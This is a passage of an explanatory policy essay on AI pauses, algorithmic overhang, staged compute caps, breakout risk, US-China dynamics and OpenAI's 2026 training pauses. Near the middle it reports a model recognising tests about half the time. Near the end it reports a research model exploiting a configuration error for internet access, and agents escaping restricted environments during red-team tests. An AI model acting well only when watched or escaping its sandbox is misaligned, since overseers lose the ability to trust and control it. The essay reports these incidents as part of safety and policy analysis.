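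Other conditions track the actual risk more closely but are easier to dispute or manipulate. A council of experts could judge whether safety research has advanced far enough, though governments might disagree with it about which risks matter most. A long period without serious AI incidents would be easy to check, but someone who wanted to prolong the agreement could deliberately cause incidents. A good record with weak models is also weak evidence that stronger ones would be safe.

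Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the agreement. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

Termination after a failure to agree is the worst outcome for algorithmic overhang, because all the limits would disappear at once. If efficiency tripled each year, training would be 243 times as efficient after five years of pause, or only 1.7 times as efficient if a research ban cut progress to a tenth of its normal pace. A preset schedule of small increases in the cap would be a safer default than termination.

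### Releasing a ninefold gain in steps

In the earlier example of a two-year halt, training becomes nine times as efficient while the supply of chips stays constant, so the first unrestricted model can be trained with 900 units of effective compute, up from 100.

Suppose governments instead let training restart but cap each run at a ninth of the old largest run, or about 11 units of actual compute. With the better methods, a run of that size produces a model with 100 units of effective compute, so the first new model is no more capable than the old one. Governments then raise the cap by a factor of about 1.7 every six months until it is back at 100 units of actual compute.

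| Months after the restart | Compute cap | Effective compute, methods frozen at the restart | Effective compute, new methods used as they appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 19 | 173 | 300 |
| 12 | 33 | 300 | 900 |
| 18 | 58 | 520 | 2,700 |
| 24 | 100 | 900 | 8,100 |

If a whitelist freezes the permitted methods, developers reach each capability level two years later than they would have without a halt. But research during those two years may create a new stock of unused gains. If developers can use new methods as researchers find them, capability grows ninefold a year instead of threefold, and after two years it catches up to where it would have been without a halt.

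The stock of gains therefore shrinks only if capability grows faster than it would from new research alone. A longer schedule makes the difference smaller. If governments raised the cap from 11 to 100 over six years, the cap would grow about 1.4x a year, and effective compute would grow about 4.3x a year instead of 3x. If they left the cap at 11 permanently, effective compute would grow at the ordinary 3x a year, but the ninefold gain would remain available to anyone who broke the rules.

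Raising the cap in steps is most useful if somebody examines each new model before the next increase, but current tests may not be good enough for that. 80,000 Hours (2026) reports in a podcast episode that about half the time, OpenAI's model Astra could tell that researchers were testing it. A model that recognizes a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Even so, a slow schedule would give companies, courts and security agencies time to adapt to each level.

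### A full halt or slow development under supervision

In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree to develop AI slowly together. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains it sympathetically in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would move all the AI chips they could find, an estimated 98.5% of the total, into data centres that both could inspect. They would then set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the most brilliant humans and use those systems for alignment research before going further.

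Alexander gives several reasons for not simply stopping, the biggest being that the deal might collapse. The main nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, but the last of them expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project using the remaining 1.5% of chips might also become dangerous after a decade or more. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving, and once a university-sized cluster could train a dangerous AI, neither side could be sure the other was complying.

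In online discussions, supporters of Plan A have added that it would be bad to pause for thirty years and then let capability rise very quickly. A defender of a full halt replied that governments able to enforce a halt could also choose a slow restart. The agency in MIRI's draft, for example, could approve gradual development once researchers had good evidence that it was safe. This reply is convincing for planned endings, because a government enforcing a halt would already have the powers needed for the staged release described above.

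One of the plan's supporters replied that such regimes often broke down in war games. If that happened, nobody could choose a slow restart. But the supporter gave no figures and did not explain how the regimes failed, so the war games are weak evidence. The risk of breakdown also counts against Plan A, which needs an agreement between the same two countries to last through the 2030s.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains why the collapse of Plan A's deal could be worse than if the two countries had never made one. The plan would restrict software progress from about 2030 while the stock of AI chips kept growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year could therefore take about two weeks if the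 deal collapsed in 2033, and a day or less if it collapsed in 2040. These estimates depend on extrapolating one uncertain rule over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

Plan A would also let unused algorithms accumulate. Companies could research new methods but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could use all the forbidden methods almost immediately.

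The plan addresses this with mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would put its data centres where the other could destroy them, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep running. Forethought doubts that this threat would be credible. Detecting a violation might take days, which could be too long, and a government that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. The violator could also copy its models and methods elsewhere before the attack. The threat would therefore reduce a hardware overhang much more reliably than an algorithmic one.

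Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments stop building AI chips and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better software. Chips would then contribute nothing in the formula for the jump, and developers would use each approved method instead of storing it. Unused gains would still accumulate if researchers found methods faster than governments wanted them used. Better software is also more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects, and it may produce models whose reasoning people cannot read. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall, but it prefers to start with software because governments could easily add chips later but would find it very hard to remove existing ones.

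The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan details how governments would monitor and threaten each other's compute but has no procedures for making decisions. A staged restart would need such procedures, because someone has to decide whether to raise the ceiling if one government thinks a new model is safe and the other does not.

### Slowing down one country at a time

The proposals that followed in the summer and autumn of 2026 mostly concern a slowdown that the United States could begin alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options. The first is a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to serve customers. The second would require them to use, for example, 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. The third would let companies use an AI model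 in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The fourth would cap each company's level of risk, as judged by independent assessors.

The first option would let some gains accumulate. Companies might generate training data before the pause and save it for later, and their staff could still find ways to run models more cheaply. The second would probably let fewer gains accumulate, because it limits experiments as well as final training runs. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, similarly proposes a hard cap on the total compute that companies use for research and development. It argues that the cap would slow algorithmic progress itself, and that a six-month ban on training runs would have significant downsides.

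Limits on research compute leave the chips in place, so if the rules lapsed, companies could move chips from serving customers to training, although they would lose revenue. The AI Futures Project considers this risk less serious for a national slowdown than for an international one, which could last for decades and leave far more compute available for a very fast takeoff if the agreement dissolved.

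Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would set another limit on the length of a slowdown. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian countries, chiefly China. During a full pause of about six and a half months, roughly the current lead, algorithmic efficiency would improve by a factor of about 1.8 if it tripled each year, or 2.6 if it grew sixfold. Amodei's limit would therefore keep the overhang small but leave little time for safety work.

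Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies she describes imply that a larger lead is always better. A government that believes this might never start a pause, or might abandon one at the first sign of Chinese progress, before anybody had prepared a gradual restart. Washington and Beijing have both rejected Amodei's proposal, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

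### How quickly somebody could break out

A party that already has the chips can return to large training runs quickly. At the chip speed MIRI's draft assumes, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the old frontier in the earlier examples, would take about 5.8 million H100-days. This table shows how long clusters of different sizes would need to train an equally capable model if efficiency tripled each year.

| Cluster | No gain in efficiency | After two years (9x) | After four years (81x) |
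|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 58 days | 6 days | less than a day |
| 10,000 H100s | 1.6 years | 65 days | 7 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 16 years | 1.8 years | 72 days |

These are minimum times. They leave out preparation, failed runs and the difficulty of making many chips work together, and they assume that new methods help equally at every scale. With the largest cluster, breakout is possible within two months even without efficiency gains. Those gains matter most for the smallest cluster, which inspectors might not find. Without them, 1,000 chips would take too long to threaten a pause of ordinary length, but after four years of normal progress, the same chips could train a model that matches the old frontier in ten weeks.

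A violator could instead use the gains to build a more capable model. With 100,000 chips and a 9x gain, a full 58-day run would have nine times the effective compute of the old frontier. If all the new methods were public, other countries with similar clusters could respond with an equally large run, and the violator's advantage would be its head start.

Secret methods would make the advantage last longer. Suppose published research triples efficiency during a pause and one country secretly finds another threefold gain. If that country breaks out, its first run would have nine times the effective compute that the same chips provided before the pause, while its rivals' runs would have only three times. A research ban could therefore reduce the total gain but leave a larger share of it with whoever had cheated.

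According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, Plan A would require all frontier companies to open-source their algorithms, so no company could legally keep a better method to itself. But secret projects could use the published methods too.

If a country hid 1.5% of its chips from the agreement and efficiency tripled each year, the hidden chips could do what its whole stock could originally do in a little under four years, provided the methods worked at that scale. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to achieve something harder, an intelligence explosion that gives it a decisive advantage. A sudden discovery could shorten either period, but a comment under *introduction for and reactions to plan a* argues that new designs that bring sudden large gains with much less than frontier compute have been rare.

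### Four months' notice

Withdrawal clauses allow countries to leave an agreement legally. Finke's proposal would let a country withdraw if extraordinary events threatened it, as several arms treaties do, but only with four months' notice.

Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members need to be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead of that country. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but one frontier facility took only about four, so Finke chose four months. This is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements. The START nuclear treaty required six months' notice, and its successor, New START, required three.

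Finke notes that construction times could fall. His calculation is also for a newcomer that still has to build data centres, whereas the agreement's members already have them. A member that gave notice could spend the four months preparing its code and data, then start training as soon as it was free to. With 100,000 chips, it could match the old frontier about two months later, even without better methods. Its rivals would have about six months' warning, which is enough time to prepare their own run but probably too little to negotiate a new agreement.

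A longer notice period would give countries more time to negotiate but would also make violation more tempting. A government that feared falling behind might start training secretly instead of waiting a year. Keeping some limits in place after a withdrawal would therefore help. The remaining members could raise their cap in steps while they watched what the departing country did, instead of abandoning the cap. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

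### Whether China could exploit an American pause

In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated how Chinese AI would develop if the United States slowed down alone. It cited the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht, and Avi Parrack of Forethought on how the United States might do this. According to ChinaTalk, the most typical proposals restrict companies' inputs to AI development, such as compute or the use of AI for AI research.

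ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are about six to seven months behind the best American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without what it calls "drafting". This includes distilling American models, copying methods that American companies have already proven, buying the same training data later for less money, and stealing secrets.

The estimate starts from work by the think tank IFP. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks Chinese developers can close about half of that gap through distillation. The 13-month lead is consistent with the earlier figures, because if effective compute grows about 15x a year, a 16-fold advantage is worth about a year. The distillation figure is less certain because there is little direct evidence of how much distillation helps.

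The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted completely, China would take about a year to catch up. At the median catch-up rate that Scher measured in 2025, a developer with a sixteenth of the compute would also take about a year to make the 16-fold efficiency gain needed to match a fixed frontier. The two estimates agree partly by luck, because Chinese developers already trail by less than a year and their chip supply can change.

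Chinese developers would find it easier to catch up with American companies than to overtake them. Once they had matched the best American models, they would have no leader to follow and would still have far fewer chips. American companies could resume with their own stored gains and could also use Chinese ones, since most Chinese developers release their best models openly, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* points out. If efficiency had tripled during a one-year pause, the first large American training run afterwards could use about three times the effective compute of the models China had just matched.

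If the United States paused for a year, it would therefore be more likely to lose its lead for a few months than to give China a lasting one. A lasting Chinese lead would be more likely if Chinese developers kept their best methods secret or, during those months, built AI systems that could do most AI research. American companies would also need time to train and test their first new models.

Recent American restrictions make it harder for China to exploit a pause. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that the rule could delay the release of Zhipu's GLM-5.5, originally planned for November, until early 2027 or later. The gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from about six months to more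 than a year if the company lost all access to overseas compute. Huawei's chips may make up part of the shortfall by 2027.

Distillation is also becoming harder. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. The defences may work less well for programming, because developers can still see the code a model writes and the steps it takes.

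ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on American companies would reduce their lead over Chinese developers but probably not eliminate it. If American companies instead kept building models but delayed releasing them by six months, Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from, so the gap might stay the same or grow. Such a delay would not create an algorithmic overhang, because American companies would already have used the new methods. The public could still see a jump in capabilities if companies skipped intermediate models and released only the latest one.

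### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 for security reasons. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. 80,000 Hours puts the delay to that run at a few weeks.

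The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found several ways out, which OpenAI says it then closed. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying this was 11 days after the pause began.

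Nobody appears to have measured a jump in capability after either pause, and one would have been very hard to detect. If efficiency grew 3x to 6x a year and research continued at its normal pace, 11 days of research would raise efficiency by about 3–6%, and two weeks by about 4–7%. The difference between two versions of the same model can easily be larger. OpenAI had also restricted much of its experimental work, so its researchers probably found fewer improvements than usual.

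OpenAI's competitors did not have to stop when it did, so the industry's best models could keep improving. The pauses provide almost no evidence about what would happen if every developer stopped for two years, but they do show how strongly competition favours a quick restart. In 80,000 Hours' example, a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind its rivals. Once AI does all the research, the same pause could put it several months behind.

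The August pause also shows how a company can lift a pause gradually. OpenAI first restored a limited way for models to run code, then assessed individual projects before allowing them to resume. It prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the more secure environments. Work resumed under new monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers.
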